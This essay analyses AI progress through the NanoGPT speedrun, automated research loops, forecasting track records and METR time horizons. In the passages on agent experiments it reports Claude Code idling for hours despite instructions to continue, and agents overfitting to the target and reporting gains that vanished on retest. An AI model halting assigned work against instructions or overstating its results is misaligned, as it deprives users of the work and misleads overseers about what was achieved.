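The researcher Keller Jordan runs the contest from a public code repository, *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024). Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a model until its loss on a fixed sample of web text is 3.28 or lower. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the word or word fragment that came next. A loss of 3.28 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−3.28), or about 1 in 27. Contestants may change almost anything except the data, the hardware and the target.

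The starting point was a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and others, which took 45 minutes to train the model in May 2024. The table shows some of the records since then.

| Date | Main change | Time before and after | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2024 | Better learning rate and position encoding | 45 → 31.4 min | 30% |
| 4 October 2024 | Muon, a new rule for updating the model during training | 31.4 → 24.9 min | 21% |
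| 19 November 2024 | Faster way of relating distant words (FlexAttention) | 7.2 → 5.03 min | 30% |
| 13 January 2025 | Less precise arithmetic in the output layer | 204 → 188.5 s | 7.6% |
| 3 September 2025 | Flash Attention 3, a faster software library | 168.7 → 163.9 s | 2.9% |
| 24 October 2025 | NorMuon, a variant of Muon | 141.5 → 140.7 s | 0.6% |
| 28 October 2026 | Hints from n-grams | 39.9 → 6.7 s | 83% |

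*N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) describes the latest record, which came from giving the model hints retrieved from n-grams (short sequences of words or word fragments). Brunborg calls this a larger improvement than all the others since 2025 combined, which is true if improvement is measured by how many times faster training became. The hints made training 6.0 times as fast, while the earlier changes together had made it 5.4 times as fast. However, the earlier changes saved more time, 174 seconds compared with 33 for the hints.

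The first five changes cut the running time by 30%, 21%, 10%, 32% and 14%. These savings add up to 107%, more than the whole running time, but each percentage applies only to the time left after the earlier changes. Multiplying the shares that remained after each change gives the fraction of the original time left: 0.70 × 0.79 × 0.90 × 0.68 × 0.86 = 0.29, or 13.1 of the original 45 minutes.

The shares multiply in any falling series, though, so the test of compounding is again whether the percentages stay constant.

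### Whether the savings shrink

| Records | Period | Total change | Average saving per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–18 | May 2024 to January 2025 | 2,700 → 204 s | 147 s, or 14% |
| 22–41 | May to October 2025 | 180.8 → 140.7 s | 2.0 s, or 1.2% |
| 42–78 | October 2025 to March 2026 | 140.7 → 85.6 s | 1.5 s, or 1.3% |

The table leaves out three records from January 2025, whose savings averaged nearly 5%, and a change in the timing rules that added about four seconds. Savings fell steeply after the first few months in both seconds and percentages. From May 2025 to March 2026, percentage savings held steady while savings in seconds shrank by about a quarter, as expected when improvements compound.

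The early savings were large mainly because contestants were catching up with published research. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, classified the first 77 records by where their ideas came from. Among the first 20, only Muon was an invention, and most of the others imported or adapted known techniques. A third of the later records were inventions. Individual gains were usually small. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes from 2025 that each saved between half a second and four seconds.

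If each record took more work than the last, progress would slow for the same effort, even with a constant percentage saving per record. METR (2026) later estimated that a 1% saving took about 16 hours of human work, and that this hardly changed as the record fell from three minutes to one and a half. Economists often write the growth rate of efficiency A as R·A^(−β), where R is research effort and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Under this formula, doubling efficiency multiplies the effort needed for a 1% gain by 2^β. That effort hardly changed when efficiency doubled, so 2^β was about 1 and β was about 0.

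There is little evidence for that. Two contributors recalled the hours they had spent on six records, and a language model estimated the hours for the rest from the code. The contributors' tools and intuition had improved while good ideas became scarcer, and they thought these two trends had cancelled out. METR doubts that the balance would hold over a wider range. It did not hold earlier, when a 1% saving cost about $200 of labour, compared with $2,500 later, although the $200 excludes the research that contestants borrowed.

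In mid-March 2026, a forecaster could have used the previous five months of data to project the record for late October. Compounding at a constant percentage gives about 39 seconds. A straight line through the times falls just below zero, and one through the number of training runs per hour gives 53 seconds. The record was 39.9 seconds just before Brunborg's change, so the compounding forecast was almost exactly right about the long run of small steps. Brunborg's n-gram hints then left that forecast nearly six times too high. The hints were worth about 130 average steps, while no record between early 2025 and April 2026 had saved more than 8%.

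### The arithmetic of repeated steps

If each of n steps improves a result by a fraction g, the result ends up at (1 + g)ⁿ times its starting level. This holds only if every gain lasts and the steps do not overlap. Suppose two changes each remove 10% of a program's running time when tested alone. Together they leave 81% of the original time if each removes 10% of whatever time remains, but 90% if both remove the same wasted work.

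Speedrun contestants measure each change against the latest record, so the published savings already allow for overlap. Multiplying gains from separate papers does not account for it. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, a 2026 study of AI agents in a related contest, the language model Kimi K3 deleted two changes that had produced its previous record because a newer change had made them useless. Another model found pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together.

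The frequency of the steps and the persistence of the gains make an enormous difference over a year.

| Pattern of gains | Level after a year, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|
| 1% a week | 1.68 |
| 1% a day | 37.8 |
| 1% every second day | 6.1 |
| 1% of the starting level every day, without compounding | 4.65 |
| 1% on the first day, each later gain 0.1% smaller than the one before | 21 |
| 1% on the first day, each later gain 1% smaller than the one before | 2.6 |

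In the last row, the second day's gain is 0.99%, and the daily gain takes about ten weeks to halve. Even this mild decline brings the year's result below what simply adding undiminished gains would give. Continuing for longer would barely help, because all the daily gains, continued forever, add up to only 100%, and the result can never exceed about 2.7 times the starting level. A forecaster who compounds correctly but overlooks the shrinking gains would predict a result 14 times too high after one year.

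The popular claim that getting 1% better every day makes a person 37 times better in a year assumes that every day brings a gain, no gain is ever lost and the percentage never shrinks. It also applies only to abilities that can improve 37-fold. Someone who runs a mile in ten minutes would run it in 16 seconds a year later. Even the speedrun, with dozens of contributors and many published techniques left to adopt, averaged only about 0.5% a day from May 2024 to March 2026. From January 2025 onwards, the average was 0.2%.

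### Running without pause

If each step takes c days and yields a fractional gain of g, the gains compound to a factor of (1 + g)^(365/c) over a year. Halving the time per step therefore squares that factor. A 1% gain every week compounds to a factor of 1.68 in a year, and a 1% gain every half-week compounds to 2.8.

A machine can shorten the cycle just by working all 168 hours of the week, 4.2 times as long as a person with a 40-hour job. Suppose both make a 1% improvement for every 40 hours of work. If each improvement applies only to the original version, the person's gains add up to 52% in a year and the machine's to 218%, also 4.2 times as much. If each improvement builds on the last, the person reaches 1.68 times the starting level and the machine 8.8 times.

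Continuous operation on its own only adds output in proportion to the hours worked. Improvements compound when each gain carries into the next step, which a person working office hours can also achieve. Extra hours also don't help much when gains shrink with each step. In the example with a ceiling of 2.7, completing 4.2 steps a day instead of one would raise the year's result only from 2.64 to 2.71.

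*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, shows that working without interruption can bring little benefit. Two AI agents spent two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of seconds. OpenAI's Codex almost never paused. Anthropic's Claude Code repeatedly stopped, treating the work as finished, and was idle for about 22 hours in the first session despite instructions to continue.

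Claude Code was nevertheless well ahead when the agents exchanged notes, at 3,100 steps to Codex's 3,296. Codex had spent many of its extra hours varying the same few settings. After about 10,000 training runs, the agents had reached 2,930 and 2,950 steps, both better than the human baseline of 2,990. They also relied on newly published human ideas and about 100 staff interventions, mostly to check progress.

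### Automated loops

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is designed to build on earlier gains. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for new proposals. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made a matrix multiplication routine used in training its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. A routine that runs 23% faster takes 19% less time, so this one must have accounted for only about 5% of the total. Improving the same routine further could never save more than that 5%, so gains can keep compounding for long only if they come from many different parts of the program.

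Karpathy's autoresearch (2026) is a simpler loop. An AI agent edits a training program, trains a small model for five minutes, and keeps the edit only if the loss falls. In March 2026 Karpathy reported that the agent had tried about 700 changes in roughly two days, and that about 20 of them (3%) helped.

Those changes came from nanochat, Karpathy's project for training a small chatbot. Its main measure, according to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, is the training time needed to outperform GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Together the 20 changes cut that time from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or 11%, an average of 0.6% for each change kept. A forecaster who counted all 700 trials as successes would have overestimated the number of improvements that compound.

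AI agents have also worked on the speedrun. By March 2026 four records credited an agent alongside a person, though nobody outside those teams knows how many attempts failed first. METR then ran six agents on record 78, giving each up to $10,000 and five days. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1%. Based on METR's estimate of human costs, the same gains would have cost $2,500–3,750 in human labour.

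GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of the program, and its final version contained five main changes. The contest's maintainer would have accepted four of them and rejected the fifth as too closely fitted to the exact target. The agent measured a total gain of 1.6–1.7% from the five changes, but roughly 40% of that gain disappeared when METR retested the final program.

Newer models did much better in Prime Intellect's August 2026 study, which covered 153 runs by 18 models. The agents again tried to reduce the number of training steps, working without internet access. They started at 3,290 steps, and the best human result was 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 after 8.7 days, closing 82% of the gap.

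Fable 5's gains shrank quickly, however. It cut the number of steps by 8.5% on the first day and by an average of 1.3% a day after that. If it had kept up the first day's rate, it would have finished at about 1,500 steps, far fewer than it or any person achieved. As in the early months of the speedrun, the first gains came from methods close to those in published research, although the agents had to find them without looking anything up. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method.

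### Whether the gains carry over to larger models

A speedup on a small model is worth much more if it also works on the large models that companies sell. The speedrun has a second track for a model with about 350 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, while the main track began with 124 million. In January 2025, Jordan scaled up the main track's methods and cut the larger model's training time from 5.8 hours to 29.3 minutes. Training became 12 times as fast, compared with the 15-fold speedup that the same line of work had achieved on the small model.

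In an earlier test on a larger model, the version of 18 October 2024 trained 1.5 billion parameters to the level of GPT-2 for $233 instead of $576, cutting the cost by a factor of 2.5, according to *Modded-NanoGPT*. On that date, the speedrun's improvement on the small model was between 3.4 and 3.8 times. Most of the gain therefore carried over to a model twelve times as large. Jordan expects some of the techniques to fail at larger sizes, particularly those that impose extra structure on the model.

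Muon has spread further than the contest's other changes. Chinese developers used it to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, which are thousands of times larger than the speedrun's model. Many of the other changes went into nanochat. In a note that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy calculates that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2 had fallen from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 in January 2026. That is a fall of about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year, though cheaper computing accounts for part of it.

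Karpathy's loop found its 20 changes on a small version of nanochat, and they also worked on a version with twice as many layers. By contrast, the speedrun's maintainer described the changes that METR's agents found as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models.

### What limits the pace

The same program gives a slightly different loss each time it runs, because training starts from random numbers. A contestant claiming a record must therefore run the program enough times to show that its average loss meets the target, with less than a 1% probability that luck explains the result. Halving the size of a gain quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. As gains shrink, progress slows because each one adds less and takes longer to confirm.

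Timing differences between machines can also be larger than the gain from an improvement. In one case that METR describes, a contributor reran the code that held the record of 86.10 seconds, and it took 86.74 seconds. The new version took 86.22 seconds on the same machine, which was slower than the official record but 0.52 seconds faster than the old code on that machine. The maintainer subtracted those 0.52 seconds from the official time.

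Jordan once waived the statistical test for changes that should affect only speed. Records 22 to 25 later turned out to have probably averaged a loss of 3.281, just above the target. Jordan kept these records because the likely cause was a separate change that Jordan had made.

An automated loop is especially vulnerable to noise because it tries so many variants. If 650 variants made no difference, the luckiest would still look about three standard deviations better than average, and a loop that keeps whatever scores best would record this luck as progress. This happened to two older models in METR's test, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, whose apparent gains vanished when METR repeated the runs.

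The better agents in Prime Intellect's August study measured the noise in their results. They tested borderline changes several times before rejecting them and retried failed changes whenever the program had changed. Many also discovered that two versions are easier to compare if both start from the same random numbers. Weaker models often abandoned an idea after one bad result, sometimes one caused by their own programming error.

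Computing power mattered more to the agents than to people. Experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most of METR's agent runs, partly because the agents always had 32 chips available and used them wastefully. The two human contributors METR interviewed had each spent only $3,000–4,000 on computing across all their records, and one said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

Faster training also shortens every later test, which could speed up progress. This kind of feedback on the growth rate would matter far more if AI sped up AI research in general. Test time cannot have been the main limit in the speedrun, because training became 13 times as fast in the first seven months, when tests took longest. Shorter tests may have helped later. Contestants set 37 records in the five months to March 2026, up from 20 in the previous five months.

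Good ideas remained scarce throughout. One contributor spent three days on about 30 ideas before finding the one that saved 3.1%. In one phase of the May experiment, Prime Intellect told both of its agents to test only new ideas, and neither improved on the baseline.

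## Forecasts of AI progress compared with what happened

Since 2021, several groups have asked people for numerical forecasts of AI progress, and many of the target dates have passed. Most of the questions concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that researchers use to score AI models. Others concern revenue, public opinion or the date of a milestone.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, 89 superforecasters (people with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and 80 experts made predictions about AI and other possible threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published in September 2025, scores their predictions on the 38 of 172 questions that had known outcomes by then. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what AI later achieved.

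| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it by more. General improvements in language models raised all four results together, so the four errors are not independent.

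The same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. A general habit of extrapolating technology linearly would not produce forecasts 32 and 60 times the actual figure.

Some of the error in AI forecasts came from sudden jumps in performance, as on the MATH benchmark. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) describes an earlier round in which paid forecasters predicted a best score of 12.7% by June 2022. The actual best score was 50.3%, because a single model, Minerva, had raised the record from 7%. The forecasters already expected the score to nearly double within a year, but no smooth projection from 7% would have come close to 50%.

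Minerva's result appeared just as the tournament's first-round forecasts were due. In that round, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, barely above what Minerva had already achieved. Steinhardt attributes these low forecasts to the superforecasters missing Minerva's jump, and suspects that the experts did better partly because they had heard of it. An outdated starting figure therefore explains much of the error. The experts' later median for 2024 was 80%, and Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) records a best score of 94.8% by the start of 2025.

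Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend or one that assumed no change. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that both rules benefited from questions about rare events that did not happen and about quantities that change slowly. The rules' success is therefore little evidence that trend extrapolation would have worked for AI.

### Why benchmark scores are hard to extrapolate

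A benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot compound for long. A score of 40% that grew by 70% a year would pass 100% in the second year. A forecast that adds a fixed number of points every year would also pass 100% eventually, and it omits the acceleration that often occurs while scores are low.

The natural model for the share of problems solved, p, is the standard S-curve with a ceiling of 100%. The odds of solving a problem, p/(1 − p), then grow exponentially at a constant rate. Suppose a model starts at 2% and its odds double every period. Its scores are 2%, 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57%, 72%, 84%, 91% and 95%. The score almost doubles each period at first, then gains about 15 points a period, then slows. Someone who saw only part of this series could mistake steady progress for exponential growth, linear growth or stagnation.

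The next table shows how three forecasting rules performed on MATH and FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems from the research group Epoch AI. Each rule repeats an earlier change in the score, adjusted for the length of the forecast.

| Earlier change | Forecast date | Add the same points | Multiply the score | Multiply the odds | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 7% → 50.3% in the year to June 2022 | June 2023 | 94% | 361% | 93% | 69.6% |
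| MATH, 50.3% → 69.6% in the next year | January 2025 | 99% | 113% | 89% | 94.8% |
| FrontierMath, 2% → 40.7% in 2025 | End of 2026 | 79% | 828% | 96% | 94% by September |
| FrontierMath, 24% → 40.7% in 2025 | End of 2026 | 57% | 69% | 60% | 94% by September |

No rule works consistently. Multiplying the score gives impossible results in three of the four cases. Adding points is slightly more accurate than multiplying the odds in one case and much less accurate in another.

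The two FrontierMath rows differ only in their starting figure. The best score was 2% until December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of about 24%. Epoch AI's test of o3 gave 18.7%. For this benchmark, the forecast depends more on whether the forecaster counts o3 as 2024 or 2025 progress than on whether they add points or multiply odds.

The 94% score comes from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. FrontierMath added a harder fourth tier in mid-2025, but the score almost certainly covers only the original three, because Todd's 40% score for the end of 2025 matches the 40.7% that a forecasting survey recorded for Tiers 1–3.

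The highest achievable score on a benchmark can also be below 100% if some questions are faulty. Epoch AI cites estimates that 5–10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, contain errors. A forecaster who is right about the rate of progress can therefore still predict too high a score near the ceiling.

### The survey of forecasts for 2025

In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people forecast several measures of AI progress for the end of 2025. Most had heard of the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or social media posts. The group was unusually bullish, since half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the outcomes.

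| Measure | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = expert reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
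| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right because it fell between the medians of two groups that erred in opposite directions. The median was about 30% too low among people who answered before the o3 announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards.

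Forecasts for Cybench were 20 points too low. Few forecasters explained their answers, but Epoch AI found that some had relied on a feeling that the tasks were hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores because those might suggest that their models were dangerous. These forecasters could have judged the technology correctly but misjudged what companies would publish.

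On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, several forecasters overestimated progress. They argued that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-curve, and so predicted a score close to the practical maximum of about 90%. Actual scores were lower, even though models had collectively solved 87% of the problems at least once.

Progress was uneven when measured in odds of success. From the baseline to the end of 2025, the odds rose more than eightfold on both Cybench and OSWorld, but only 1.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified, counting from o3's score. The median forecasts implied increases of 3.0-fold on Cybench, 4.6-fold on OSWorld and 2.9-fold on SWE-bench Verified. Forecasters had expected fairly similar rates of improvement on the three tests, but no single growth rate could have been right for all of them.

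Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. The outcome fell within 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified, 70% of those for Cybench, and only 58% of those for revenue.

### The revenue forecast

Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. It has no ceiling of 100%, so it is a better test of whether forecasters extrapolated linearly. The median forecast of $16 billion was about half of the actual $30.4 billion.

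The survey's $4.7 billion baseline was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2024 OpenAI was earning $5.5 billion a year and Anthropic $0.9 billion, a total of $6.4 billion. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold during 2024. This implies that revenue was about $2.0 billion at the end of 2023 and rose by $4.4 billion in 2024.

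| Method | Forecast for the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Add 2024's increase to $6.4 billion | $10.8 billion |
| Survey median | $16 billion |
| Multiply $6.4 billion by 2024's growth factor of 3.2 | $20.5 billion |
| Multiply $6.4 billion by the survey median's implied factor of 3.4 | $21.8 billion |
| Actual | $30.4 billion |

The sources cover slightly different sets of companies. The $6.4 billion figure excludes xAI, but the outcome includes it, and Todd's growth rates exclude Google's Gemini. These differences probably matter little, since Todd's growth factor for 2025 is 4.7 and the figures in the table imply 4.75.

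The median forecast was 3.4 times the baseline that respondents saw, slightly above the growth multiple for 2024. Adding the previous year's increase to that baseline would have given only $9.1 billion, so the typical respondent was not extending a straight line. On a logarithmic scale, the outdated baseline accounts for 48% of the error and the low forecast growth rate for the other 52%.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, made the same mistake. In a review of her predictions on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she writes that she must have multiplied the baseline by a growth factor that seemed right, which gave about $17 billion. She had also misread the question as asking for total revenue over the year, but concluded that this had not affected her answer. Epoch AI likewise doubts that misreading the question explains the survey's result, because anyone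 who multiplied the baseline would have reached the same number under either reading.

Revenue growth sped up partly because the two main companies were growing at different rates. Todd puts OpenAI's growth at 3–4 times a year and Anthropic's at 10 times. If OpenAI's revenue grows 3.5-fold from $5.5 billion and Anthropic's grows tenfold from $0.9 billion, their combined revenue reaches about $28 billion after one year, 4.4 times the starting total. The following year, the total grows 5.6-fold because Anthropic makes up more of it, even though neither company's growth rate has changed. A forecaster who compounded only the combined figure would miss this acceleration. These growth rates are known in hindsight, though, and in late 2024 it would have been bold to assume that Anthropic could grow tenfold again.

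Forecasters also seem to have assumed too low a growth rate for 2026. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, but the companies had already reached $100 billion by July. This forecast does not look linear either, since repeating 2025's increase of $24 billion would have given only about $54 billion.

Cotra forecast that the three companies' total revenue would reach $110 billion in December 2026. She called this roughly a fivefold increase, but it is 3.6 times the starting figure of $30.5 billion. A fivefold increase would be about $150 billion. Even a forecaster who thinks in multiples can choose a figure that does not match the stated rate.

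### Todd's comparison of forecasters

In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with forecasts by several groups. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and events they expected within six months took between six and 18 months.

Todd's own forecasts were higher than most but still far too low on two benchmarks. In August 2025, Todd predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% by the end of 2025.

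One of Todd's explanations is almost pure linear extrapolation. Todd had not fully appreciated that, when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is equivalent to going from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. This is unusually direct evidence because it comes from the forecaster, but it is still a recollection, and Todd gives more weight to uncertainty about the trend. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so Todd's forecasts often assumed a rate halfway between the old and new trends.

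Doubling the score is also a rough rule that works only for low scores. Going from 2% to 4% or from 10% to 20% slightly more than doubles the odds, but going from 40% to 80% multiplies them by six. A forecaster who corrected the first mistake by doubling every score would soon forecast scores that are too high.

Superforecasters can compound correctly and still give low forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster predicts that self-driving cars will provide 2.2% of ride-hailing trips in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030, which is almost exactly one doubling a year. The experts' median for 2027 was 7.3%, more than three times as high. Any disagreement about 2027 was therefore about the starting level or the growth before then, rather than whether growth compounds.

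In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous problems with a $1 million prize each) was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%, having expected a larger gap between answering hard questions and finding new ideas. Forecasters had no series of past values to extend, so a mistaken view of what the task required explains the error better than linear extrapolation does.

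Todd's comparison covers a limited set of measures, most of which happened to change quickly. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on total employment and economic output so far.

### Biological Anchors

Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* estimated when AI would match human abilities in general. It used compound growth throughout, but its forecast now looks much too slow. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews the report's assumptions.

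The method compares how much computation is available for training an AI with how much a human-level AI would need. Cotra estimated the requirement from several comparisons with biology, such as the computing capacity of the human brain, and took a weighted average. Available computation grows as companies spend more and chips get cheaper. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for a given result, so Cotra multiplied available computation by the gain in algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute". If effective compute must grow by a factor G and grows m-fold each year, human-level AI arrives after ln G / ln m years. Cotra's median date for human-level AI was 2053.

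The assumptions about spending and chip prices were fairly accurate. Cotra left out the increasing length of training runs, which also raised the total. The largest error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, but Epoch AI later estimated that it improved by about 200% a year, or threefold. Over ten years, 30% a year compounds to a factor of 14 and 200% to a factor of 59,000.

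Cotra based the low rate mainly on a study of image recognition in which the computation needed to match a 2012 model halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. She then assumed slower progress than in the study, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a human-level AI that nobody has built. An improvement of 30% a year corresponds to a halving time of about 32 months, twice that in the study.

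That adjustment was reasonable, but it went in the wrong direction. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress is much slower on easy tasks than on hard ones, because researchers have already found most of the efficiency gains on easy tasks. Matching a 2012 image model was an easy task by 2019. On a logarithmic scale, Cotra's adjustment accounts for about three-tenths of the gap between 30% and 200%, and the choice of task accounts for the rest. Cotra acknowledged in the report that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

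Computation used in training has grown about 3.6-fold a year. Combined with algorithmic progress of 30% a year, this makes effective compute grow 4.7-fold a year, compared with 10.7-fold using Epoch AI's estimate of algorithmic progress. If both rates stayed constant, the faster one would shorten a 33-year wait from 2020 to about 21 or 22 years, moving the date from 2053 to the early 2040s. This calculation is only a rough guide because the real model was more complex. By 2022, Cotra had moved her own estimate to 2040.

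The forecast got the growth rate wrong, but its date for human-level AI could still prove right, because neither 2053 nor human-level AI has arrived. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* treats the date as implausible because most current estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, considers superintelligence in 2027 a realistic possibility. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports much later dates from a panel polled in spring 2026. The median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster 2047, for AI that outperforms highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century.

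### Forecasts that ran too fast

The largest proportional error in the AI Digest survey was the forecast for public concern, which was 3.2 times too high. The revenue forecast was 1.9 times too low. Some respondents expected job losses and safety fears to push the figure for public concern above 5%. Epoch AI suspects that many others chose a round number, which is easy to do when the correct answer is below 1%.

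Individual forecasters also overestimated benchmark scores. Cotra's predictions for 2025 were too high on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. The Epoch AI analyst who reviewed the survey had expected FrontierMath scores to be clearly above 50% by the end of 2025, because the analyst gave too much weight to o3's sudden jump. On RE-Bench, some respondents predicted scores above 1.82, the highest average the tasks allow.

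For 2026, though, Cotra was wrong to expect a slowdown. She predicted that models would score about 80% on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 by the end of the year, a few points below what her broader forecast implied, because progress usually slows as scores approach the maximum. Models had reached 94% by September.

Company leaders' forecasts were up to a year early. As with the epidemic estimates, an error looks smaller when measured in time than in amount. For a quantity that grows 4.7-fold a year, a forecast that is one year early is 4.7 times too high on its target date, which is a larger miss than the survey's revenue forecast.

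*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario describing a very rapid takeoff, was too fast on some measures and too slow on others. In the scenario, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. Todd cites an estimate that events overall have moved 70–90% as quickly as in the scenario. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the scenario greatly overestimates the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. Naam doesn't dispute that AI does well on benchmarks, but argues that they leave out the messiness of real work.

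Predictions on social media often assume much faster progress than actually happens. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a claim that an AI agent called Manus would need only six more months of improvement to replace half of all white-collar jobs. Claims in such lists tend to be chosen because they are striking, so they can't be used to measure how often people are too optimistic. A better test is to pool all the questions in a tournament. Open Philanthropy published an analysis of AI forecasts on Metaculus that did this and found no overall bias towards predicting progress that was too slow or too fast. It used the final forecasts before each question closed, when forecasters had the most recent information, so it is weaker evidence about forecasts made years ahead.

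The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2016 that AI would replace radiologists within about five years, one of the best-known forecasts that proved too fast. According to Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), Hinton now calls this "way early" and gives two reasons. Cheaper and faster readings led hospitals to perform more scans instead of employing fewer radiologists. He had also based his idea of the job on a former student who only read scans, while most radiologists do much else. Hinton forecast employment from progress on a single task, and a more accurate growth rate for scan-reading software would not have corrected that error.

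## The length of tasks that AI can complete

Benchmark scores stop at 100%, so Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues proposed a measure without that ceiling, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. METR, where they did the work, keeps a chart of time horizons that has become the best-known evidence of exponential progress in AI. Critics dispute the shape of the curve and how well time horizons reflect AI's ability to do real work.

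### From human times to a time horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each one. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, contractors with about five years' experience attempt most of the tasks, and METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times they took when they succeeded. An AI agent then attempts each task six times.

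METR fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. If a task takes people a time t, the model's probability p of completing it follows

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)ᵝ,

where h is the 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the odds are 1, so the model succeeds half the time. A success rate of 80% requires odds of 4, which puts the 80% horizon at h × 4^(−1/β). With β at 1, that is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview roughly fits this pattern, with about 16 hours at 50% and 4 hours at 80%.

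In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the AI critic Gary Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar and points out that a chart of tasks that models complete half the time doesn't address reliability, the main weakness of current AI. Under the formula, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and β at 1 would reach 99% success only on tasks of about ten minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort it. But the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so a stricter standard lowers the line on a logarithmic chart without making it much flatter.

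A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they complete much faster. The even chance of success is an average, and the chance on a particular two-hour task can be much higher or lower. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always solved about a third of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours and always failed another third. The human times are those of newcomers, and someone who already knows the project would often need much less time.

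### Doubling times and error ranges

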